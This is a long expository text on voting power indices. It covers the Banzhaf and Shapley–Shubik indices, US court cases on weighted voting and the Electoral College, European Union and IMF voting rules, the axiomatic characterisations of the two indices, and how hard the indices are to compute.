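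The court's judges reasoned that a member who represents 5% of the people should have a 5% share of the power, as each member would in a body of twenty with one vote each. In such a body, each member's chance of deciding a majority vote is about 18%. The court's test also differs from Penrose's square-root rule for representatives, which *An Analysis of Weighted Voting Systems Using the Banzhaf Value* (Walther, 1976) derives for county boards. Under that rule, a town four times as large as another should have twice the power, while under the test in *Iannucci* it should have four times as much.

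Counties continued to use weighted voting after the ruling. Walther found that at least 22 of the 57 New York counties outside New York City had adopted it by 1976. In its 2022 slides for county officials, the New York State Association of Counties still presented the Banzhaf index as the way to compare voting power with population (NYSAC, 2022).

### What happened in Nassau

Banzhaf took part in *Iannucci* as *amicus curiae*, someone who advises the court without being a party. The court records do not support the claim, made in some accounts, that he sued Nassau County and won. Lawrence Franklin and others began the Nassau case, *Franklin v. Mandeville*, in 1968, and Banzhaf is not among the named parties or the lawyers on appeal.

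The winning complaint was also nearly the reverse of Banzhaf's. It came from residents of Hempstead, the largest town, whose supervisors had the most power in Banzhaf's table. According to the New York Court of Appeals' *Franklin v. Mandeville* (1970), Hempstead had 57.12% of the county's people but only 49.6% of the board's vote, because the county charter barred any town from casting more than half. The trial court had found this unconstitutional in November 1968, and the higher courts agreed.

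The court's 49.6% also casts doubt on the table. Hempstead's 62 votes are 53.9% of 115, a share the charter would have forbidden. If each municipality was entitled to one vote for every full 10,000 residents, Hempstead would have been entitled to 72 votes and the others to 28, 21, 2 and 2, for a total of 125. Half of 125 is 62.5, so the charter would have cut Hempstead to 62 votes, and 62/125 is exactly 49.6%. The votes that Hempstead lost apparently stayed in the total.

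If a majority meant more than half of that total, the quota was 63 and the game was [63; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2]. The two Hempstead supervisors together then fell one vote short. Each of them had 15 swings, Oyster Bay had 11, North Hempstead had 7, and Long Beach and Glen Cove had 3 each, so nobody was a null player. Banzhaf's general point still holds, but the famous example probably uses the wrong quota.

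The board had to produce a new plan after the 1970 census. In *Franklin v. Krause* (1973), the New York Court of Appeals approved one that a computer analyst had found after reviewing more than 2,000 combinations. Charo gives its weights: 35 for each Hempstead supervisor, 32 for Oyster Bay, 23 for North Hempstead, 3 for Long Beach and 2 for Glen Cove, with a quota of 71. The two Hempstead supervisors again fall one vote short on their own. Checking the other coalitions shows that [71; 35, 35, 32, 23, 3, 2] has exactly the same winning coalitions as [63; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2]. If the old quota was indeed 63, five years of litigation and a computer search did not change any supervisor's power.

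The approved plan gave Hempstead's supervisors 30 of the 54 swings, about 55.6%, which was close to the town's share of the population. This count treats the two supervisors as independent, but Bernard Grofman and Howard Scarrow, whom Charo quotes, objected that they came from the same party, held the town's top offices and invariably voted together. If they were counted as a single bloc of 70 votes, the bloc would need only one ally to win, and nobody could win without it. It would have 15 swings and each of the other four members would have one, so its share would be 15/19, or 78.9%. (The published figure is 88.9%, which does not fit the weights.) Weighted voting in Nassau nevertheless lasted until a federal district court found it unconstitutional in 1993.

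### The Supreme Court declines

Federal judges were less receptive to the index than New York's. In *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971), a case about Indiana districts that each elected several legislators, the US Supreme Court called Banzhaf's method theoretical because it left out party, race and past voting. According to Charo, Justice Harlan replied that the Court's own arithmetic was just as far from political reality and differed mainly in being simple enough to do on one's fingers.

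The issue returned with New York City's Board of Estimate, which controlled zoning and city contracts and shared control of the budget. The mayor and two other citywide elected officials had two votes each, and the five borough presidents had one each. Brooklyn, with 2.2 million people, had the same vote as Staten Island, with 350,000. Residents of Brooklyn sued. The city defended the board with the Banzhaf index, which made the inequality look smaller.

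On most matters, New York City's Board of Estimate voted under the rule [6; 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1]. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989) records 48 decisive votes for each borough president and 104 for each citywide official, 552 in total. These figures count each swing twice, so the actual numbers of swings are 24 and 52. The opinion describes the 552 as voting combinations, but eight members can vote in only 256 ways. The 552 is the sum of all members' decisive votes, so a borough president's 8.7% is a normalised share. The unnormalised Banzhaf value is 24/128, or about 19%.

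To find a citizen's power, the city divided each official's share by the square root of the population that elected the official, then added the results for the four officials each citizen helped elect. With the populations in the case, this gives a Staten Islander about 26% more power than a citizen of an average-sized borough, and a Brooklyn resident about 5% less. The total deviation is the sum of these two percentages, which the city put at 30.8%, though other methods gave very different answers.

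| What the method compares | Total deviation |
|---|---|
| Citizens' power on the Banzhaf index, through all four officials | 30.8% |
| Population per vote, with the citywide votes shared among the boroughs | 78% |
| Population per borough president | 132.9% |
| Borough presidents' Banzhaf shares and their boroughs' populations | 338% |

The last figure comes from Charo, who supported the index but left the citywide officials' votes out of the final comparison. A lawyer could therefore use Banzhaf's count to make the board look either better or worse than the traditional method did.

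The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Banzhaf index, used the 78% figure instead and found the board unconstitutional. Justice White gave two main reasons for rejecting the index. He wrote that the right to vote has value apart from the chance of deciding an election, so citizens are wronged if they have fewer representatives than people in a neighbouring district of equal population. He also wrote that the index ignored partisanship, race and voting habits, and did not describe how the board worked in practice. Justice Blackmun would have found the board unconstitutional even using the city's figure of 30.8%, which he considered too high.

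Voting records supported the objection about practice. Charo reports that between February 1980 and March 1983 the board took 13,380 votes, of which 96.8% were unanimous. Eight people tossing coins would all agree less than 1% of the time. But in the remaining 424 votes, the three citywide officials voted together 111 times, or 26%, compared with the 24% that coin tosses would have produced. The coin-toss model did well on this one feature of the contested votes.

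### 3.312 votes

Banzhaf's most widely discussed result concerns the Electoral College, which formally elects the US president. Each state has a number of electoral votes and nearly always gives them all to the candidate who wins the state. Banzhaf calculated that citizens of small states were at a disadvantage, although many people had assumed the opposite because small states have more electoral votes per person. Based on the 1960 census, he found that a citizen of New York had 3.312 times the voting power of a citizen of the District of Columbia.

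The calculation combines the chance that a state's bloc of electoral votes decides the election with the chance that one citizen decides how the state votes. New York had 74 times the population of Alaska, so by the square-root law a New Yorker's chance of deciding the state was about a ninth of an Alaskan's. But New York had 43 electoral votes against Alaska's three, more than fourteen times as many, which more than offset the smaller chance. By the exact figures, a New Yorker had 1.8 times an Alaskan's power.

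Banzhaf explained the advantage with a smaller case. Suppose everyone in a district has one vote, but three of the voters must vote as a bloc, following the majority among themselves. Each of the three decides the bloc's vote half of the time. Half of three votes is 1.5, which is more than the one vote each would control alone. In a bloc of five, each member is decisive 3/8 of the time, which is worth 1.875 votes, and in a bloc of nine the figure is 2.46.

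For the first step, Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley had used the Shapley–Shubik index and a team at IBM used Banzhaf's count, with very similar results for the 51 blocs. The voting rule had a much larger effect. If states divided their electoral votes in proportion to the popular vote, an Alaskan would have more than five times the power of a Californian. If most electors came from separate districts, the ratio would be about three. Banzhaf favoured a direct national vote, in which every voter has the same power.

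### Coin tosses against election returns

The square-root law makes a prediction that anyone can check: elections should be much closer, in percentage terms, in larger electorates. If a million people toss coins, the gap between the two sides will almost always be below 0.3 percentage points. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, compared this prediction with real results. They took the winning margin in each state in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 and fitted a curve of the form

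margin = c × n<sup>α</sup>

where n is the number of voters. Coin tosses imply that α is −0.5. If margins had nothing to do with size, α would be 0. The best fit was −0.16.

They repeated the test on elections to state legislatures and both houses of Congress, and on national elections in Europe from 1950 to 1998. In every set of elections α was closer to 0 than to −0.5, and overall it was about −0.1. A voter's chance of being decisive depends on the likelihood of a close result divided by the number of voters, so it falls roughly as 1/n<sup>0.9</sup>, which is much nearer to 1/n than to the 1/√n of the square-root law.

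The difference is large enough to reverse Banzhaf's comparison. With α at −0.16, New York's population, 74 times Alaska's, reduces a voter's chance of deciding the state about 37-fold instead of ninefold. Having 14 times the electoral votes no longer makes up for this, and a New Yorker has roughly 40% of an Alaskan's chance of deciding the election. Estimates from election forecasts for 1952 to 1992, which also account for how the states lean, show a weaker effect. Gelman and colleagues report that the chances varied little with state size, although voters in the very smallest states had slightly more power.

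A simulation by Gelman and colleagues shows why the coin-flip model fails. They took the presidential vote in each congressional district, shifted each year's results so that the country was evenly split, and then assigned the 435 districts to states at random. This removed the swings of opinion that move a whole state, region or country together. The best-fitting α became −0.494, almost exactly what the square-root law predicts. Real voters read the same news and live through the same recessions, so their votes do not average out as independent coin flips do.

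### Judging the rule

Banzhaf had anticipated part of this criticism. The 1968 article distinguishes between inequalities caused by the rules and those caused by how people use their votes. A Republican in a solidly Democratic state has little chance of affecting the result because of the neighbours' opinions, which may change. Banzhaf argued that we should judge a rule's fairness only by what is inherent in it, and that no one can say in advance which combinations of votes will occur most often, so on this view the index was not meant to predict elections.

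The reply works well against the objection that Utah is safely Republican, but less well against the finding about margins, which does not depend on who lives where. Knowing nothing about voters' opinions justifies treating the two sides alike, but not assuming that voters choose independently. Gelman and colleagues point out that other models are just as free of political detail. If the chance of voting for a party is unknown and varies from election to election, the 1/n rule follows without any information about which party is ahead. Someone designing a constitution would still have to choose between this model and the one with independent voters, and the data favour the model with a varying chance.

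This criticism applies mainly to the second step of the calculation, where millions of citizens elect a representative. Within a council of six or fifteen members, the index counts coalitions that the rule allows. If Luxembourg has no swings, its vote cannot change the outcome, whatever the other members' opinions. The relative size of two members' values depends on the coin tosses, but the difference between 1/√n and 1/n arises only in large electorates.

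### Square-root weights for Europe

The European Union has faced this choice each time it has redesigned the Council. In 1958 West Germany had about 175 times as many people as Luxembourg, so under Penrose's square-root rule it should have had about 13 times the power. If a voter's chance of being decisive falls as 1/n<sup>0.9</sup>, as it does in real elections, the ratio should have been about 100. Gelman and colleagues therefore consider weights proportional to population basically fair, and square-root weights unfair to people in large countries.

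Supporters of the square root also had to solve a technical problem, since a country's power need not be proportional to its weight. In 2004 Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski, of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, found that a suitable quota almost removes the discrepancy. Give country i, with population N<sub>i</sub>, the weight √N<sub>i</sub>. Under coin-toss voting, the weight in favour is on average half of the total, with a standard deviation of half the square root of the combined population. They set the quota one standard deviation above the average:

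quota / total weight = ½ × [1 + √(sum of N<sub>i</sub>) / (sum of √N<sub>i</sub>)]

At this point the bell curve for the weight in favour changes from bending downwards to bending upwards, so it is nearly straight. A country's chance of a swing is the area under the curve across a strip as wide as the country's weight, and where the curve is nearly straight, this area is almost exactly proportional to that weight. For the present 27 members, the quota is about 62% of the total weight.

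Poland campaigned for a square-root system in 2007 under the slogan "square root or death", but the other governments preferred the present double majority of states and population. Counting states favours citizens of small countries, while counting population favours citizens of large ones if each citizen votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way.

Coleman's power to act helps show how the double majority would work with more members. At present, 55% of the states means 15 of 27. If each government voted by coin toss, at least 15 would vote yes 35% of the time, so the Council's power to act cannot exceed 35%, and the population condition lowers it further. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor examined enlargement to the Western Balkans in 2025. If all six states there joined, the Council would have 33 members and 55% would round up to 19. The upper limit would then fall to 24%,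 mostly because rounding makes 19 of 33 a noticeably stricter requirement than 15 of 27.

Special majorities have a similar effect at the International Monetary Fund. In a study of its voting in 1999, Leech found that the United States, with about 17% of the votes, had considerably more than 17% of the normalised Banzhaf power over ordinary decisions, which need a simple majority. The most important decisions need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them alone, and its power to prevent action is 1. But the same threshold makes it very hard for any country, including the United States, to get a proposal through. Leech therefore recommended that the Fund use simple majorities for all decisions and choose weights that give each member the power it ought to have.

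## Axioms and probability models that separate the indices, 1975 onwards

Shapley's four axioms leave only one way of scoring players across all cooperative games, but most of those games are not voting games. If we add two voting games, the coalition of all voters has value 1 in each and so 2 in the sum. No coalition in a voting game can have value 2, so the sum is not a voting game and additivity never applies. *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (2019) notes that other weighted sums of voting games are almost never voting games either.

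Without additivity, the other three axioms barely constrain the scores. In the committee [51; 50, 49, 1], they require only that B and C have equal scores and that all three scores add up to 1. A's score could be 2/3 (the Shapley–Shubik index), 3/5 (the normalised Banzhaf index), or 0.

### The transfer axiom

Pradeep Dubey solved this problem in 1975 by combining voting games in a different way. Take two rules, v and w, for the same voters. Under the rule "v or w", a coalition wins if it wins in at least one of them, and under "v and w" it must win in both. Both combinations are voting games. Dubey's *transfer* axiom requires that

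score in (v or w) + score in (v and w) = score in v + score in w

for every voter. Any average of marginal contributions passes this test if its weights do not depend on the game. A coalition that wins under both rules counts twice on each side of the equation, and one that wins under only one of them counts once on each side.

The committee is the "or" of two unanimity games, u(AB), in which A and B must agree, and u(AC), in which A and C must agree. Their "and" is u(ABC), in which all three must agree. The axiom therefore gives

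score in the committee = score in u(AB) + score in u(AC) − score in u(ABC)

Shapley's proof uses the same breakdown, except that here every game in it is a voting game. The breakdown works for any voting game because each one is the "or" of the unanimity games for its minimal winning coalitions. *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index* (Haimanko, 2025) sets out the resulting formula, which adds and subtracts scores in unanimity games until no coalition is counted twice. An index that satisfies transfer is therefore determined by its scores in unanimity games.

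*Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom* (Einy and Haimanko, 2011) gives an equivalent version that is easier to interpret. It requires that when a rule changes, the change in each voter's power depends only on which coalitions start or stop winning. Suppose a committee of A, B and C can pass a motion only if A and B agree, and we change the rule so that A and C can also pass one together. The Shapley–Shubik indices of A, B and C change by +1/6, −1/3 and +1/6, and their Banzhaf values by +1/4, −1/4 and +1/4. The changes are the same if we start from a committee in which B has a veto and needs one ally, where letting A and C win together produces majority rule.

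It is not obvious that power should work this way, since a new winning coalition might matter more under one rule than another. Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, shows that for the Shapley–Shubik index it is enough to require transfer among games without veto players, if voters also have the same power whether we count the coalitions that can pass a proposal or those that can block one. In the committee, A can block alone, and B and C can block together. Counting swings among all blocking coalitions again gives A three and B and C one each. Both indices give voters the same power under either count in every voting game, so this property does not help us choose between them.

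### What total power must equal

Dubey proved that the Shapley–Shubik index is the only index that satisfies transfer, symmetry, the null-player condition and efficiency (in a voting game, the scores add up to 1). In 1979 he and Shapley gave a similar set of conditions for the Banzhaf value in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*. *Voting Power*, a handbook chapter by Napel (2017), sets out these four conditions, which keep the first three but replace efficiency with the requirement that the scores add up to the total number of swings divided by 2<sup>n−1</sup>.

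The proofs differ only at this point. As in Shapley's proof, the t voters who must agree in a unanimity game get equal scores and everyone else gets zero, so a total of 1 gives each of them 1/t. Each of the t voters has a swing when the other t − 1 are in favour, which happens in a fraction 1/2<sup>t−1</sup> of the coalitions, so the Banzhaf total gives each of them 1/2<sup>t−1</sup>. When two voters must agree, both indices give each of them 1/2. When three must agree, the scores are 1/3 and 1/4. Putting these into the formula for the committee gives A

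- 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 on the Shapley–Shubik index;
- 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4 on the Banzhaf value.

The normalised Banzhaf index satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player condition, so by Dubey's theorem it must violate transfer. A's normalised scores in the committee and u(ABC) are 3/5 and 1/3, which add up to 14/15. Transfer requires this total to equal the sum of A's scores in u(AB) and u(AC), which is 1.

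Neither condition on the total is a strong argument for its index. The Banzhaf condition already contains the count of swings that the theorem is supposed to justify, and Napel calls it artificial. Efficiency looks more natural but assumes that voters have the same total power under every rule, which supporters of the Banzhaf value deny.

Several authors have therefore looked for a condition that separates the indices without setting the total directly. *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2001) gives two lists of axioms, one for each index, that differ in only one axiom. As Einy and Haimanko describe it, the Shapley–Shubik version applies when a rule changes so that one minimal winning coalition no longer wins. The coalition's members lose power and the other voters gain it, and the axiom requires the total loss to equal the total gain.

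If AC stops winning in the committee, A and C each lose 1/6 on the Shapley–Shubik index and B gains 1/3, so the total loss equals the total gain. On the Banzhaf value, A and C each lose 1/4 and B gains 1/4, so the average loss equals the average gain. This Banzhaf result holds in general. Each member of the coalition loses exactly one swing, and each outsider gains one because the coalition now needs that outsider to win. The indices thus differ in whether the two groups' total changes are equal in size or each voter's change is.

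Einy and Haimanko object that balancing totals is very close to efficiency, because it makes total power the same in every game. Their weaker condition requires only that if one voter's power rises between two rules, some other voter's must fall. Together with transfer, equal scores for interchangeable voters, and a score of 1 for a dictator and 0 for a null player, this condition singles out the Shapley–Shubik index. The Banzhaf value violates it because every member of a committee of three gains when majority rule replaces unanimity. Anyone who thinks that all three members do gain influence will reject the condition for the same reason they reject efficiency.

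Haimanko (2025) tries to avoid this problem by taking games without veto players and making one voter at a time inactive, so that the others must win without that voter's support. The condition is that a voter's power should equal its average power in these reduced games. Under majority rule with three members, a member has no power when inactive, and must agree with the other active member to win when someone else is inactive. The member's average power is therefore (0 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 1/3 on either index, which matches its Shapley–Shubik index in the original game but not its Banzhaf value of 1/2. Even a weak form of the condition, combined with transfer and the scores for dictators and null players, leaves only the Shapley–Shubik index. The condition does not mention a total, but it includes the case in which the voter is inactive and powerless. Without that case, the average in this example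 would be 1/2, the same as the Banzhaf value.

### When two voters merge

Lehrer (1988), in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value*, characterised the Banzhaf value with an axiom that concerns merging players and does not involve the total. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2014), in *Decomposition of the space of TU-games, Strong Transfer Invariance*, state that under this axiom, if two players merge into one, the new player's score is the sum of the two old scores.

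If B and C agree to always vote together, they become a single voter with 50 votes. A also has 50 and the quota is 51, so each side needs the other to win a vote.

| | A before | B and C before, added together | A after | B and C after, as one voter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 2/3 | 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Banzhaf value passes this test in every game. When the merged player joins a coalition S, it contributes as much as B and C would by joining one after the other, in either order. Averaging the two orders gives half the sum of four separate contributions: B's to S and to S with C, and C's to S and to S with B. The merged game has half as many coalitions to average over, so each has twice the weight. This doubling cancels the half, so the merged player's score is the sum of B's and C's old scores.

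According to Béal and colleagues, André Casajus showed in 2012 that this axiom and one other condition are enough to characterise the Banzhaf value. The other condition is that a player who adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount.

Normalising hides this property. Counting Nassau County's two Hempstead supervisors as a bloc raises their combined normalised share from 55.6% to 78.9%, even though the bloc's unnormalised Banzhaf value, 15/16, equals the sum of their separate values, 15/32 each.

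When B and C merge, their combined Banzhaf score stays the same while A's falls from 3/4 to 1/2, which may seem strange. On the Shapley–Shubik index, B and C gain the 1/6 that A loses. If the three are dividing a prize, that gain makes sense, because A can no longer offer the deal to whichever of B and C asks for less. If they are voting on proposals from outside, B and C have given up the chance to disagree with each other, and it is less clear why this should increase their influence. The axiom covers mergers of only two players at a time. If A then joins the merged pair, the single remaining voter has a Banzhaf score of 1, while the three original scores added up to 5/4.

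Béal and colleagues give another characterisation, which shows more directly what equal weights mean. If some value moves from one coalition to another, a player who belongs to both should get the same score as before. In Shapley's cornfield, the landlord produces 6 with one peasant and 9 with two, so the landlord's Banzhaf value is (0 + 6 + 6 + 9)/4 = 5.25. If 2 units moved from the coalition of all three to the coalition of the landlord and the first peasant, the landlord's Banzhaf value would still be (0 + 8 + 6 + 7)/4 = 5.25. The landlord's Shapley value would fall from 5 to about 4.67, because the Shapley value gives the coalition of both peasants twice the weight of either peasant alone.

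### Young's monotonicity condition

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, derives the Shapley value using *strong monotonicity* instead of additivity. This condition requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's score must be at least as large too, so a player with identical contributions in two games must get the same score in both. The Shapley value is the only symmetric and efficient value that meets this condition.

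Comparing the committee with a second game illustrates the proof. In the second game, a single player is worth 0, any two are worth 1 and all three are worth 2, so by symmetry and efficiency each player gets 2/3. In both games, A contributes nothing alone and 1 by joining B, C or both. Because these contributions are the same, A must also get 2/3 in the committee, and B and C share the remaining 1/3 equally. Young proves the general case by repeating such comparisons, breaking the games down step by step.

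The Banzhaf value is also symmetric and strongly monotonic, so efficiency again separates it from the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value gives A 3/4 in both games, but in the second game it also gives each of the other players 3/4, so the total is 9/4 instead of 2.

Young's theorem does not hold within voting games alone. Giving every voter 1/n is symmetric and efficient, and it is strongly monotonic because the scores never change. In the larger class of games, equal division is not strongly monotonic, because a player's share depends on the total even when the player contributed nothing to it. The second game in the comparison, in which three players are worth 2, is not a voting game. Anyone who uses the theorem to defend the Shapley–Shubik index must therefore accept using games about money to answer questions about votes.

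### Semivalues

If efficiency divides the indices, we can drop it and see which values remain. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) did this in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, keeping four conditions. When games are added together or multiplied by a constant, the scores must add or scale in the same way. Scores must not depend on the players' names. They must not be negative in games where extra members never reduce a coalition's value. In a game where each player always adds a fixed amount, each player must get that amount. A value that meets these conditions is called a *semivalue*. It averages a player's marginal contributions, using weights that depend only on the size of the coalition joined.

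For a fixed set of players, any non-negative weights are allowed if they add up to 1 over all the coalitions a player can join. The theorem of Dubey and colleagues is more restrictive because it covers games of every size. Adding a null player to a game should not change anyone else's score. Each coalition of the old players now appears twice, with and without the null player, so the two new weights must add up to the old one. For the empty coalition in a three-player game, this gives 1/3 = 1/4 + 1/12 for the Shapley value and 1/4 = 1/8 + 1/8 for the Banzhaf value.

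Dubey and colleagues proved that weights satisfy this requirement at every size exactly when they come from a probability distribution for a number p between 0 and 1. For a coalition of s players in a game with n players,

weight of S = average of p<sup>s</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n−s−1</sup> over that distribution

The expression p<sup>s</sup>(1 − p)<sup>n−s−1</sup> is the probability that exactly the members of S vote yes if each of the other n − 1 voters independently votes yes with probability p. If p is always 1/2, every coalition has weight 1/2<sup>n−1</sup> and the semivalue is the Banzhaf value. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the expression averages s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, which gives the Shapley value. Weber (1979) adds in *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games* that the Shapley–Shubik index is the only semivalue that always adds up to 1 in voting games.

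### One probability for every voter

This theorem allows us to compare the indices without ranking their axioms, by asking how often a voter is decisive at each value of p. In the committee, A is decisive unless B and C both vote no, which happens with probability (1 − p)². A's chance of deciding the result is therefore

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

Suppose a motion passes when A and at least one of B and C vote yes, and each voter independently votes yes with the same probability p. A is decisive when B or C votes yes, with probability 2p − p². B is decisive when A votes yes and C votes no, with probability p(1 − p) = p − p². At p = 1/2, these probabilities are the Banzhaf values, 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B. Averaging uniformly over p from 0 to 1 replaces p with 1/2 and p² with 1/3, which gives the Shapley–Shubik indices, 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for A and 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for B.

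Guillermo Owen's *multilinear extension* gives the same curves for any game and also allows voters to have different probabilities. If A, B and C vote yes independently with probabilities a, b and c, the committee passes a proposal with probability

f = ab + ac − abc

The three terms correspond to u(AB), u(AC) and u(ABC). A's chance of being decisive is b + c − bc, the rate at which f increases with a. If b and c both equal p, this is again 2p − p².

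Philip Straffin used this approach in 1977 to contrast two assumptions, which Napel summarises. Under *independence*, each voter's probability is drawn separately, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. No term of b + c − bc contains the same probability twice, so we can replace each probability with its average of 1/2, which gives the Banzhaf value. Under *homogeneity*, one p is drawn for all voters, which gives the Shapley–Shubik index.

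Under homogeneity, some proposals are popular and others are not, so learning that B is in favour makes it more likely that C is too. The probability that both vote yes is 1/3, compared with 1/4 under independence. With n equal voters and majority rule, homogeneity gives each voter a 1/n chance of deciding the result, which fits the election returns analysed by Gelman and colleagues better than the square-root law does.

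But drawing p evenly from 0 to 1 is also a strong assumption, because it makes near-unanimous votes as likely as close ones. This helps explain why the two indices disagree about the United Nations Security Council. At p = 1/2, a permanent member decides the result about 5% of the time. At p = 0.9, the figure is about 66%, because the other permanent members are usually in favour and a veto is often decisive. An elected member is decisive less than once in 20,000 votes at p = 0.9. The Shapley–Shubik index includes these popular proposals, while the Banzhaf value is calculated only at p = 1/2.

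Weber argues that the Banzhaf value requires voters to hold beliefs that contradict one another. Suppose everyone joins a coalition at a random moment between 0 and 1. A voter who joins at time t finds that each of the others has already joined with probability t. To obtain the Banzhaf value, each voter must expect to join at exactly 1/2 while everyone else joins at a random time, and they cannot all be right. This is a good objection to deriving the Banzhaf value from voters joining one by one. It does not apply to Penrose's coin tosses, where the same 2<sup>n</sup> equally likely combinations of votes determine every voter's chance of being decisive. Those chances need not add up to 1, because several voters can be decisive in the same vote.

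### A large shareholder among small ones

Setting p = 1/2 and averaging over all p can give very different results when one voter is much larger than the rest. Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, considers a game in which one voter has 20% of the total weight, many small voters share the rest equally, and a proposal needs 50% to pass. Milnor and Shapley (1978), in *Values of Large Games II*, call such games "oceanic" because the small voters form a large mass with no order or cohesion.

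With enough small voters, almost exactly a fraction p of them vote yes, so they contribute 0.8p of the total weight. The large voter is decisive when this is below 0.5 but at least 0.3, which means that

0.375 ≤ p < 0.625

This range covers a quarter of the interval from 0 to 1, so the Shapley–Shubik index approaches 1/4. The Banzhaf value uses only p = 1/2, the middle of the range, so it approaches 1. If a large voter holds a share w < 1/2 of the weight, the range has width w/(1 − w), which is also the limit of the Shapley–Shubik index.

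Petróczy's figures show how quickly the indices separate. The Banzhaf values in the third column follow from the binomial distribution.

| Small voters | Large voter's Shapley–Shubik index | Large voter's Banzhaf value | Large voter's normalised Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.5% | 94% | 47.7% |
| 100 | 24.8% | 99% | 74.4% |
| 300 | 24.9% | nearly 100% | 99.9% |

The answer stays near 1 as long as the small voters' support is between 37.5% and 62.5%, so p need not be exactly 1/2. A shareholder with 20% of a company would therefore decide almost every close contest, but few of the routine proposals that nearly everyone supports. Which index is more useful depends on which votes we want to count. Petróczy cites Dennis Leech's finding that the Shapley–Shubik index tends to understate the real influence of the largest shareholders, and for this reason uses only the Banzhaf index to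 study the IMF. On the normalised Banzhaf index, the 191 members' power is closest to their vote shares when the threshold is 58% or 59%.

Weber found that the normalised index can also behave very erratically in such games. Suppose three large voters have weights of 40, 30 and 20, very many small voters share a weight of 10, and the quota is 55. If every voter decides by coin toss, about half of the small voters vote yes and contribute about 5, so the large voters need about 50 between them. The second and third together have exactly 50, so when they are the only large voters in favour, the small voters decide the result. This gives the small voters so many swings in total that the normalised indices of all three large voters approach zero.

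If a tiny amount of weight moves from the small voters to the first voter, the second and third fall just short without the first. The three large voters are then in the same position as the members of our committee, with normalised indices of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. If the weight moves the other way, any two of the large voters win and each has an index of 1/3. The first voter can therefore raise its normalised index from about zero to 1/3 by giving up weight. Weber concludes that only the Shapley–Shubik index is suitable for weighted voting. But the unnormalised Banzhaf value does not have this problem, because it rises from 1/2 to 5/8 to 3/4 as the first voter's weight rises through 40. Weber's example is therefore a strong argument against normalising but a much weaker one against counting swings.

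### Why the rankings agree

The two indices always rank the voters in a weighted voting game in the same order, even when their values differ widely. If voter i has at least as much weight as voter j, replacing j with i never makes a winning coalition lose, so i contributes at least as much as j to any coalition that contains neither.

Voter i also contributes at least as much as j when the other voter has already joined. Both then complete the same coalition, S with i and j, but i joins S with j while j joins S with i, and S with j wins only if S with i does. We can therefore pair each coalition i might join with one of the same size that j might join, and i contributes at least as much in every pair. Every semivalue gives the two coalitions in a pair equal weight, so none ranks j above i. The two indices also agree on ties, because both give every coalition some weight, so i scores higher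 on both if it contributes more in any pair.

The argument works only if one of the two voters is at least as useful as the other in every coalition. Weighted voting guarantees this, but other rules may not. Napel gives an example from Straffin in which two chambers must both approve a proposal. The first has four members with one vote each, and approval requires two votes. The second has one member with two votes and three with one each, and approval requires three votes.

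| | Member of the first chamber | One-vote member of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf value | 0.188 | 0.172 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.093 | 0.105 |

Neither member is always more useful, because each helps to carry a different chamber and cannot replace the other. At p = 1/2, the member of the first chamber is decisive slightly more often. At p = 0.8, the first chamber nearly always has the two votes it needs without any particular member, so its member's chance of being decisive falls to about 9%, compared with about 16% for the member of the second chamber. The Shapley–Shubik index averages over all values of p, which reverses the Banzhaf ranking here. In a weighted voting game, two voters' chances of being decisive can never switch order in this way as p changes.

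## Computing power in large voting bodies, 1960 to 2025

Either index is easy to work out by hand for a committee of three, but every extra voter doubles the number of coalitions to check. Each of the 51 blocs in the Electoral College can join 2<sup>50</sup> coalitions, about a thousand trillion. For each of the IMF's 191 members, the number has 58 digits. *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games* (Uno, 2003) put the practical limit for programs with exponential running times at about 30 voters for a one-hour run.

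Computer scientists have proved that no fast method can compute the indices for every weighted voting game, unless many other famously hard problems are easy too. The hard games have enormous weights, unlike most real voting bodies. Exact indices for the Electoral College, for example, have existed since 1962.

### Counting swings means counting solutions

Luxembourg had no power in 1958 because the other countries' weights were all even and could not add up to eleven. When the weights have no such simple pattern, it can be very hard to tell whether some of them add up to a given total.

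Given a list of whole numbers with an even sum T, the question of whether some of them add up to exactly T/2 can be turned into a voting game. Each number becomes a voter's weight, one more voter has a weight of 1, and the quota is T/2 + 1. The added voter has a swing only at a coalition with weight T/2, which is one vote short of the quota, so this voter's swings correspond one-to-one with the solutions to the original problem.

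For example, the numbers 6, 5, 4 and 3 add up to 18, so the game is [10; 6, 5, 4, 3, 1]. Two coalitions, 6 + 3 and 5 + 4, have a weight of 9, so the last voter has two swings among 16 coalitions and a Banzhaf value of 1/8.

In *NP-completeness for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, Matsui and Matsui (1998) use this construction to prove that deciding whether a voter has any power is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. Here the proof is a single coalition in which the voter has a swing. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it, so a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for every problem in NP, but nobody has found one.

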